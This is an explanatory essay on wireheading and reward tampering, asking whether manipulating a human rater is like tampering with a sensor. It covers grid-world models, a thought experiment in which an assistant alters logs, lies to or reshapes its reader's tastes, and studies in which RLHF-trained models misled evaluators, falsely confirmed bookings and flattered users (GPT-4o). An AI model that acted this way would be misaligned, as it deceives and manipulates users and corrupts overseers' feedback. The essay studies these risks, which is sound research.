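# Modifying the human as wireheading: how far the comparison with sensor tampering holds

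## Rewards, sensors and wireheading

Wireheading means gaining reward by acting on whatever delivers or measures the reward, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. It passed through science fiction into artificial intelligence (AI), where it describes a machine that raises its score by interfering with the scoring. The simple cases involve equipment, such as a camera, a counter or a line of code. But many AI systems learn from scores that people give, and what people believe, want and say can change too. It is harder to settle whether changing the person belongs in the same class as tampering with a sensor.

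### Agents and their rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. An agent is a system that takes actions and receives a number, the reward, as it acts. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The horizon is how far ahead rewards count, so an agent with a horizon of five steps gains nothing from a plan whose only reward comes on the sixth.

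*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy world that helps distinguish the terms. The agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

In that first version the designer's wish and the installed rule agree, but in general they may not. The intended reward is the reward that would correctly score the task. The implemented reward is the rule actually in use, and the agent receives only that rule's output, $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the rule's settings at that time. The designer would like it to receive $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the correct settings. The reward channel is everything between what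 happens in the world and the number that reaches the agent: the camera, the software that interprets the picture, the rule, and the memory cell that holds the result. An agent can raise its number by improving the world or by altering the channel.

### From rats to software

As a postdoctoral fellow in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, James Olds discovered by accident that electric current in certain parts of the brain works as a reward. In his account, reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, an electrode missed the part of the midbrain he was aiming for, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock. Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

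Thompson's memoir describes a test that is closer than the famous lever test to what AI researchers later took from the work. Olds withheld food from a rat for 24 hours and then put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. The rat would get the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, where it always stopped without going on to the food. For a hungry animal, reward ordinarily accompanies eating, but here the current supplied the reward without the food.

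*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives a more uneven record than the popular version, in which rats press the lever without eating or sleeping until they die. Some rats pressed as often as 7,000 times an hour, and well-fed rats crossed a more painful electrified grid to reach the current than hungry rats would cross to reach food. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Persistence also depended on where the electrode was placed. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued as long as their bodies held out, while those with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably once they had access around the clock. There is stronger evidence that rats neglect food than that they neglect sleep. A later review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, also reports that rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

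The word "wireheading" comes from the novelist Larry Niven. In his novella "Death by Ecstasy", first published in 1969 as "The Organleggers", a detective's friend is found dead in a locked apartment, apparently of starvation, with a device plugged into his head that stimulates his brain's pleasure centre. Niven called people with this habit wireheads.

In AI, the idea was theoretical at first. According to the encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel, and that its users would then fail to train it to do anything else. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent that no real computer could run. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, described the 1954 rat experiment as the original case and asked which artificial agents would behave the same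 way.

### Bad rules and tampered ones

An agent can collect unearned reward without interfering with anything. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore. The robot can satisfy this rule perfectly by turning in circles. The reward channel works as designed, but the rule is poor. Researchers call this gaming the reward. Reward tampering, by contrast, means influencing the process that produces reward so that the reward no longer tracks the intended task.

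Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by where in the process it happens. Reward-function tampering changes the rule that turns information into reward. In their second version of the grid, the installed rule at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the rule. Two other squares hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on either square flips its setting between plus one and minus one. An agent that simply maximizes reward sets both to plus one and collects both rocks and diamonds.

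Input tampering feeds the rule false information about the world without changing the rule itself. In a third version of the grid, the agent and the rule both get a view of only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, as if it had taped small pictures over its camera lens. An agent scores highest by filling the whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal.

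The delusion box is the extreme case of input tampering. Ring and Orseau imagine a mechanism that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program that the agent writes for it. At the start it passes everything through unchanged. They then ask which kinds of agent would reprogram it, and for an agent that maximizes reward the argument is short. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, because a working box pays 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box therefore wins once

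$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, a probability of two thirds is enough. A higher average reward for honest work raises the required probability, which reaches certainty only if honest work already yields the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined over its observations would also use the box, as would an agent that gets credit for predicting its observations (it would program the box to produce something easy to predict). The exception is an agent that gets credit for learning about its environment. Once it has established that the box exists, it can't learn anything more about the outside world from signals it generates itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. These results are about idealized agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" and "arguments" rather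 than theorems. They show which behavior would best serve an agent's goal if the agent were intelligent enough to find it.

Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat and its lever, but Everitt and colleagues classify the rats under reward-function tampering and the box under input tampering. They differ because the underlying models connect observations to reward differently. In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward is part of the observation, so a box that rewrites observations rewrites the reward directly, much as the electrode did. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a rule computes the reward from the observation, so a forged observation affects the reward only through that rule. They also consider input tampering a kind of gaming, since the rule rewards something it should not. They use "wireheading" mainly for direct interference with the reward function, while the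 broad sense covers any gain from acting on the channel.

They remark that a bare description of an environment and its rewards does not show reward-function tampering. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward rule, and under what conditions the user expects that rule to be correct. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the settings. The remark matters a good deal for human scorers, because people's settings are not marked out in this way.

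### When people supply the rule

Counting diamonds is easy, but nobody knows how to write a comparable formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models (the systems that write the text in chatbots) therefore base the reward on human judgements. The language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give a numerical score to an answer to a given request. The usual method uses the gap between two scores to predict which answer the person will choose. The probability that she prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices. The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning. The model is the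 agent, its text is the action, and the reward model's score is the reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the way the language model wrote before this training.

No one needs to be present during that last stage. People are involved again when the developers collect new comparisons on newer answers, and any influence the answers have had on those people can then affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues call improper influence of this sort feedback tampering and count it as reward-function tampering.

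### The path rule

To work out when tampering pays, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision of the agent, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second, and the arrows never run in a loop. (Dotted arrows into a square mark what the agent can observe when it decides.)

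An agent has an incentive to influence something if it can affect that thing and doing so raises its reward. It can therefore have such an incentive only if the thing lies on a directed path from one of its actions to its reward, which one can check by eye. In the second grid, one path runs from the action through the positions of the diamonds to the reward, and another runs from the action through the settings of the rule to the reward, so the agent could have an incentive to influence either the diamonds or the settings. It has no incentive to influence the colour of the user's hat, which does not affect the reward, or the weather, which might affect the reward but which the agent cannot change.

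A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path that is present means only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow allows for an effect without guaranteeing one. For example, if the installed rule already gave the maximum reward in every situation, the settings would still lie on a path from action to reward, but the agent would gain nothing by changing them. A path also doesn't show whether a given system will find the opportunity. Everitt and colleagues expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them.

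A diagram also does not show which path is illegitimate. Everitt and colleagues decide this by judging what is in the user's interests. They want the agent to earn its reward through the diamonds because the user benefits from diamonds and hardly ever benefits directly from a change in the settings.

### Beliefs, preferences and reports

The reward channel can also include a person, as when a meal-planning program receives a score from 1 to 10 each week from its only client. She wants low-salt food (a preference), thinks this week's soup is low in salt (a belief, which may be false), and types an 8 (a report).

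The program could raise that 8 to a 10 without planning a better meal. It could mislabel the soup, which would change what she believes about it. It could withhold next week's menu until she types a 10, which would change her report but not her beliefs about the soup or her tastes. Or it could add a little more salt every week until she likes salty soup and gives it a 10 even when it is accurately labeled.

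We can distinguish the first case from the last by telling her the whole truth. Her score for the soup drops once she learns that the label was false, but her new taste for salt remains even when she knows how it came about. A preference change in the strict sense is a change in what a person wants that remains when she is fully and accurately informed.

The false label looks a lot like a picture taped over a lens, and the extorted 10 looks like a falsified counter. The acquired taste is harder to classify. It seems to resemble the flipped settings in the grid, since the same soup and the same information now produce a higher number. Everitt and colleagues seem ready to count at least some influence on people as tampering. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to generate more "likes", and say that if this is true, and if the algorithms'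 task is to serve useful content, then present-day systems already tamper with their reward process. But their analysis assumes an intended task, $\Theta_*$, that stays fixed whatever the agent does. For the meal planner, the nearest thing to $\Theta_*$ was the client's own wish for less salt, which the program changed. It is therefore unclear whether changing the person who does the scoring is another kind of tampering.

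## How a person becomes part of the reward channel

The best argument that changing the scorer is another kind of tampering is based on her position in the reward channel. In the diamond grid, a camera, some software and a rule turned the state of the goal area into the agent's reward. When a person does the scoring, she replaces them, and the reward depends on what she sees, believes, wants and types, much as it once depended on the camera and software. An agent could therefore gain by interfering with her for the same reason it could gain by interfering with the equipment.

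### Ten days with one reader

Suppose an assistant writes a woman a briefing every morning, and she scores it from 0 to 10 every evening. A log stores the scores, and the assistant's reward is the log's total after ten days. She gives a well-researched briefing a 6 and filler, mostly rewritten headlines, a 2. Ten days of well-researched briefings earn 60, compared with 20 for ten days of filler.

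The assistant can also score 0 on day one by spending the day on raising its later scores for filler. It could alter the log so that it records every later score for filler as a 9. It could convince her, falsely, that experts check the filler, so that she rates it 9. Or it could give her a taste for filler, so that she rates it 9 because she now likes it. In each case, the assistant then writes filler for nine days at 9 points a day, for a total of 81.

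An assistant that maximizes reward therefore does better with any of these detours than with honest work if its horizon is longer than three days. Over $n$ days, the reports earn $6n$ and a detour earns $9(n-1)$.

The assistant receives a 0 followed by nine 9s whether it altered the log or the reader, so the reward favours neither detour. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make this point more generally in *REALab*, which describes a simulator they built at the AI company DeepMind to study tampering. They argue that interfering with the function that computes feedback is no different from falsifying its output at every step, as long as the feedback that arrives is identical. Here, the reader's taste is that function, and the log holds its output.

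The detours, like the meal planner's tricks, differ in what happens once the reader learns the truth. The rating for filler returns to 2 after the altered log or the lie, but stays at 9 after the change of taste.

When exposure is likely, the safest thing for the assistant to tamper with is a preference. Suppose she will find out everything just after scoring day five. An assistant that lied or altered the log gets four 9s, and its best option is then to go back to reports for the last five days. Its total is 66, assuming that the old entries stand and she bears no grudge. An assistant that changed her taste still gets 81.

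### The chain, link by link

Each step between the briefing and the reward has a rough counterpart in a machine that scores the world with a camera and a program.

| Link | Counterpart in the machine | What the assistant could do there |
|---|---|---|
| World: the briefing itself | The diamonds in the goal area | Write a better report, as intended |
| Perception: what she sees | The camera and its lens | Hide the corrections page |
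| Belief: what she takes to be true | The software that interprets the picture | Claim falsely that experts check the filler |
| Preference: what she wants | The settings of the reward rule | Give her a taste for filler |
| Report: the score she types | The output of the rule | Withhold tomorrow's briefing until she types a 9 |
| Record: what the log keeps | The memory cell | Alter the log |
| Reward: the number the assistant receives | The same number | Overwrite its own counter |

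The comparison holds closely for perception. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski imagines a system that has learned from examples to recognize successful bridge-building and then plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. To fool a human judge, it would play the video on her screen instead. Everitt and colleagues call an influence on observations input tampering only when it takes the relation between the world and the observation outside the range of variation that the designer intended. An agent that turns its head changes its view without tampering. Similarly, an assistant can put the main story at the top of a page and stay within any sensible range, but hiding the corrections would be tampering.

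Their example for belief is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reader who thinks experts check the filler has likewise drawn a wrong conclusion from the signals she received. The damage a false belief does depends on what feedback the designers collect. Kumar and colleagues describe a supervisor with inaccurate news sources who approves of things she would reject if she knew better. If the designers had used her bank balance as the measure instead, her mistake would not have affected it.

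The disputed link is the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw a causal influence diagram for a system that recommends articles and earns reward from clicks. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs an extra circle for interests that the records do not capture. An arrow runs into that circle from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change what they care about. Other arrows run from the circle to the next set of clicks and from those clicks to the reward. By the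 path rule, the system may have an incentive to change its users' interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the path they describe covers leading a user to believe a false claim as well as changing her tastes. They also call user tampering distinct from reward tampering, and their diagram suggests a reason. The rule in their system counts clicks in the same way whatever happens to the user. Her interests are among the causes of those clicks, which makes her part of the world that the rule measures. In the ten-day example, the score she types is the reward, so her taste acts as the rule itself. An action can reach the reward through her in both cases, but only in the ten-day example does she do the measuring.

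How strongly recommendations change people is a separate question. In a 2020 review, Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which recommendations shifted how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. That shift in reported enjoyment could come from suggestion as easily as from a new taste. They also report that most large studies of recommendation algorithms and political polarization had found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

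An assistant can change what its user reports without threatening them. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen, which is mostly harmless but may make parts of the satisfaction survey harder to notice. The survey's designer would have counted text size as part of the task, but it may also affect the feedback.

The record of preferences can mislead even when everyone who contributes to it is honest. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, when a request contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and stored the best and worst of each four as a pair. In 41% of the pairs, the winner mentioned AI and the loser did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%.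 When human judges followed the same procedure, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But the preference data recorded only which answer won, not why, and a reward model trained on it scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77% of closely matched cases. Reinforcement learning on that reward model raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues had deliberately linked the keyword to answer quality, and when answers with and without it were about equally good, the keyword did not spread. The experiment is evidence that a model's own outputs can skew the record of honest judgements, but not that a model would arrange this unprompted.

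### A rule that can change

Everitt and colleagues put the parallel into a formal model. In a textbook model of reinforcement learning, the reward rule is out of the agent's reach. Here the observed reward $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ can drift away from the intended reward $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, because the settings change from one step to the next according to

$$P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t,\Theta_*,S_t,A_t).$$

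Tomorrow's settings depend on today's settings, the correct settings (because the user fixes mistakes), the state of the world and the agent's action $A_t$. Because the settings depend on its action, the agent can affect its reward through them, $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$, as well as through the intended path, $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$.

The reader fits easily into this model. Let $\Theta_t$ be the process that turns a briefing into a logged score. At the start, both $\Theta_t$ and $\Theta_*$ give a report a 6 and filler a 2. After the detour, $\Theta_t$ gives filler a 9, while $\Theta_*$ still gives it a 2. The assistant delivers filler for nine days, so the observed rewards total 81 and the intended rewards total 18. Ten days of reports would have earned 60 in both observed and intended reward. The calculation is the same whether the assistant changes the log, lies to the reader or changes the reader's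 taste, as long as $\Theta_*$ stays fixed.

Not every change in $\Theta$ is tampering, since users often change the rule to improve it. A user who installs a reward rule assumes, perhaps implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that the rule will then match the intended one, at least eventually. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as influencing the rule by causing some of those conditions to fail. In the model, the conditions are a list of permitted combinations of state and action. In the grid, stepping on the settings breaks a condition, but the user's correction changes $\Theta$ without breaking any.

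This definition also explains why Everitt and colleagues class feedback tampering under reward-function tampering. If developers keep fitting a rule to human feedback, whoever controls the feedback controls the rule. They imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to design its own update, which installs a rule that always gives the maximum reward. The agent could have reached the same $\Theta_{t+1}$ by editing the code in place.

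In the ten-day example, the classification of the false claim about experts depends on how the developers use the reader's score. If her score is itself the reward, the claim is input tampering, because it feeds wrong information to a rule (her judgement) that has not changed. If the developers instead retrain a reward model on her scores every month, the claim corrupts the data from which they learn the rule. It is then feedback tampering, along with the altered log and, apparently, the acquired taste.

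Whether the definition covers the reader's changed taste depends on the list of conditions. Everitt and colleagues say that the conditions typically require the agent to leave alone the rule's code and the feedback that trains the rule. That works well for code, but it doesn't settle what counts as leaving a person alone. The reader surely relied on the log to keep what she typed, and on any claim about experts being true. If she only wanted the news, she probably also relied on her tastes staying roughly as they were, but if she had asked the assistant to teach her to enjoy poetry, she would have relied on them changing. The definition covers a changed preference whenever stable preferences were among the conditions, but someone still has to decide whether they were.

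Kumar and colleagues define corruption so that a change in the user's tastes counts as corruption. Their main example is an automated personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games because her wishes are then easier to predict and therefore to satisfy. In the formal version, the true reward is her satisfaction according to her idealized preferences before any manipulation, and corruption is any difference between those preferences and the ones she reports.

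In Kumar and colleagues' simulator, a pair of blocks stands in for the person. An agent moves through a room collecting apples, and it receives its reward only as the distance between a base block and a second block that moves with each new reward. Pushing the second block falsifies the current reading, while moving the base block shifts every reading from then on. Kumar and colleagues intend the temporary error to stand for a false report and the permanent one for a changed preference. An agent trained on this reward ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them about, since moving a block changed the reading far more than an apple could.

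This is decent evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning will find such a route when the route is short. When the experimenters put the blocks too far away, the agent did not explore enough to discover that moving them increased its reward. The blocks are also cruder than a person, because they can add a constant to every later score but cannot permanently raise the score for only one kind of thing, which is what a taste for filler does.

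### Is a whole person a narrow channel?

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong defines the term without first drawing a diagram. He considers an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for increasing air pressure. The AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, takes over the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. It is also wireheading if it threatens the people who decide what signal to send. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure would be terrible, but it doesn't look like wireheading.

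Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads when, instead of advancing the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal, and the channel then stops measuring it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. The barometers are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide is on the same scale as the goal. He accepts that there is no sharp line, because the domes could grow until they merge into one around the planet.

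Everitt, replying to Armstrong, listed the preferences of a user who gives feedback among the things an agent might tamper with, along with its reward function and its observations. This seems right for the weather machine, where people are only a channel for reporting the pressure. Even if the machine changed their deepest wishes, the pressure would stay the same.

When the goal is to serve a person, she is not obviously a narrow target. A building inspector is small compared with the bridge he inspects, but a theatre audience is a large part of what matters when the goal is for the audience to enjoy the evening. In the ten-day example, the log is narrow, and the belief that experts check the filler is nearly so, because it is one belief about one product. But the reader's taste is a large part of what the assistant was supposed to satisfy, so changing it is an intervention on about the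 same scale as the goal, like the carbon dioxide.

Armstrong similarly argues that teaching to the test usually isn't wireheading, because drilling pupils in skills and facts is the kind of thing teachers do anyway. An assistant that shaped its reader's taste just by sending her a certain sort of briefing every morning would be a similar case. If it changed her taste in a day, by some trick that had no other use, there would be a stronger case for calling it wireheading. The definition thus classifies the altered log clearly and the lie fairly clearly, but whether shaping the reader's taste counts as wireheading depends on the goal and the method.

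### Easy and hard wireheading

Demski divides wireheading problems by how they could be fixed. The easy problem concerns agents that predict their future reward and act to increase it, and so gain from taking over whatever hands out the reward. The fix is to put the reward rule inside the agent and have it evaluate each possible future with the current rule. The agent then gains nothing from flipping the settings in the grid, because by the present settings this brings in no additional diamonds.

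This would solve the problem if someone could write down what the reader wants. Nobody can, so the assistant's rule has to refer to her, for instance as "how much she will like the briefings". Suppose the assistant considers giving her a taste for filler. The plan scores very well under its current rule, because she will like the briefings a great deal. The plan changes the person the rule refers to without changing the rule. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and remarks that any definition of how much a human likes a plan is usually open to manipulation.

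In the ten-day example, an assistant that cares about how much she will like the briefings gains nothing by altering the log, because she would still dislike the filler. It still gains by lying to her or changing her taste. If the rule refers instead to what she would like if she knew the truth, lying no longer helps, but changing her taste still does.

Everitt has translated the easy problem into his own terms as reward-function tampering and the hard problem as feedback tampering. The delusion box fits neither. The 2021 paper treats feedback tampering as a branch of reward-function tampering, so the translation works only if "reward-function tampering" here means direct changes to the rule. With that adjustment, it supports the parallel, because an agent that controls its training data poses the same difficulty for the designer as one that controls its trainer's wishes.

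More examples would not remove that difficulty. Demski considers a system that learns from human labels which situations count as building a bridge. The hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "whatever the people in this training exercise labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. A counterexample would normally rule out a wrong hypothesis, but here it would have to be a situation labelled both positive and negative. In the same way, "what she scores highly" fits everything in the reader's log at least as well as "what serves her" does.

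### Agents that only watch

An obvious reply is to give the agent no score that it could inflate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent and a human act in the same environment and try to maximize the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the agent has to infer it from what the human does. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that the agent never sees its rewards and may be unsure how well it has done even at the end.

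*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports that AI safety researchers disagreed about whether this removes the problem. Some held that an agent that uses its data only as evidence has no incentive to corrupt it. Others replied that the agent still sees only the human's behaviour, which is a function of the true reward, and is just as exposed as an agent that sees a score.

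The 2017 paper gives a small example, presented here with added details to make it easier to follow. A robot and a woman move together between a kitchen and a study. The robot can take them to either room with certainty or let her choose, in which case her choice influences where they end up. She prefers the kitchen. The robot's sensors fail in the study, so whenever she tries to leave for the kitchen, it sees her trying to stay. Her attempts to leave succeed half the time.

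Two explanations fit the robot's observations equally well. Perhaps she wants the kitchen, the sensors are faulty, and her attempts to leave the study work half the time. Or perhaps she wants the study, the sensors are fine, and her attempts to stay work half the time. Watching her in the kitchen doesn't help the robot decide between them, because nothing she does there affects whether they move to the study. If the robot thinks faulty sensors are less likely than working ones, it concludes that she wants the study and keeps her there for good, which is the worst it could do, even though it never tried to cheat.

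Everitt and colleagues have a more general result about agents that treat a score purely as evidence. In their example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. If the robot is designed only to find the true reward but has no information about what corruption looks like, it has no more reason to treat the shower's reward as corrupt than the reward for baking cakes. They also construct cases in which the robot ends up in the wrong place even though it knows that at most two situations are corrupt and can reach every situation and stay there. Its average loss per step is then $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of situations that might be corrupt and 1 is the highest possible reward, so with fifty such situations the loss is 0.98.

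These are worst cases, built to defeat the agent. Everitt and colleagues concede that they needed a much more elaborate construction to mislead the watching robot than to mislead an agent that maximizes a score, and that watching may therefore be safer. Their example also places the fault in the robot's sensors and leaves the woman herself unchanged.

The same problem arises, however, if the fault is in the reader herself. Suppose the assistant in the ten-day example receives no scores and instead learns what the reader wants from the pages she opens. It then needs an assumption about how people's wants show up in their behaviour. Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain that the designer must supply this assumption because true rewards never appear in the data, so the agent cannot learn the connection from experience. A common assumption is that people pursue what they want more or less rationally,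 but this does not allow for behaviour that the agent itself has tampered with. Kumar and colleagues add that many such assumptions ignore the circumstances in which the feedback arose, even though those circumstances are what tampering changes.

A reader who has acquired a taste for filler opens it every morning, promptly and with pleasure. An assistant that assumes she is roughly rational will treat this as strong evidence that she wants filler and will supply more of it, even if the assistant accidentally gave her the taste.

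## What training on human approval has done so far

Developers have trained language models on human approval for years, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects the people giving the approval. The results bear on three claims that people often conflate: that models influence people, that training rewards this influence, and that models pursue influence as a means to reward. All three are true of the briefing assistant that spends its first day shaping its reader's taste, but perhaps only one is true of a real model. A real model could change people's minds even if nobody had trained it on their reactions, and training could make it more flattering without giving it any plan to raise its score.

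### Thumbs up from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what users' ratings would reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already avoided harmful replies in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation and rated the results. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like the best-rated conversations and less like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

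| Conversation | What the model learned to do | Link involved |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it | Report: the user already has the wish and gives high ratings to replies that support it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim that the booking went through, or cast doubt on the trip | Perception and belief |
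| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it, enjoy it and give better ratings | Belief, and then mood |
| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Report |

The model picked up these habits within a few rounds. The false booking confirmation closely resembles a picture taped over a lens, since the user would have given a bad rating if she had seen the error message. In the therapy conversations, however, the user wants the drug from the start, so the model gets a good rating without changing what he sees, believes or wants. This is closer to exploiting a poor rule than to tampering with the channel, although it may well do more harm.

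Most people would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy chats in which only some users rewarded such advice. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with the rest. It still did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility and the groups differed in some other way. This is good evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour, because the same model gave sensible advice to users who didn't reward harmful advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

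The weak point of the study by Williams and colleagues is that it had no real users, and they concede that the feedback in the advice conversations is unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give such feedback. They also cite earlier work in which recommender systems learned to influence simulated users.

The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so the model had almost no time to benefit from any new taste the user acquired. The briefing assistant needed more than three days to benefit from any detour. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two steps. The experiment therefore shows that training can reward deception and flattery, but it barely tests whether training would reward slowly changing a user's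 preferences.

### Answers that convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, worked with real evaluators to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training with a reward model. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. For the stories, they used reward models shaped by other researchers' data on human judgements. For the programs, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the collection, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators rely on a few simple tests of their own.

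Hired evaluators then judged work from before and after the training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students had ten minutes for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers about the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs, while correctness hardly improved. With the reward model built for the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

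Laziness doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained story model invented more plausible quotations and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The affected link is belief, since the evaluators earned more for correct judgements and presumably wanted to make them, but drew the wrong conclusions about the work. The training used none of their judgements, so the models learned to satisfy a stand-in for human judges, and the effect carried over to real ones.

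The story half of this evidence has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut off the stories after a few hundred words. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check whether it was true. Training under these conditions could only teach a model to sound right. Carroll is also an author of the study with simulated users, so this criticism doesn't come from someone who doubts the general danger.

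Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They conclude that the missing text caused the original result, but their own control run makes this less certain. When they restored both faults but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text clearly prevented the model from learning the task, but some other feature of the original set-up must have contributed to the misleading pattern. The researchers did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

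Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a busy person who has no time to read it. Such people exist, but the story result then applies to judges who can't check the facts and models that often can't find them, which makes it weak evidence about approval training in general. The programming result has held up better. The code cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

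### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on the ratings of users, rather than paid evaluators, has already caused trouble in a product. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was strikingly sycophantic: it agreed with users and flattered them more than was warranted. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

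OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The other changes included the use of memory from earlier conversations, which can sometimes make flattery worse. OpenAI called this account an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the buttons.

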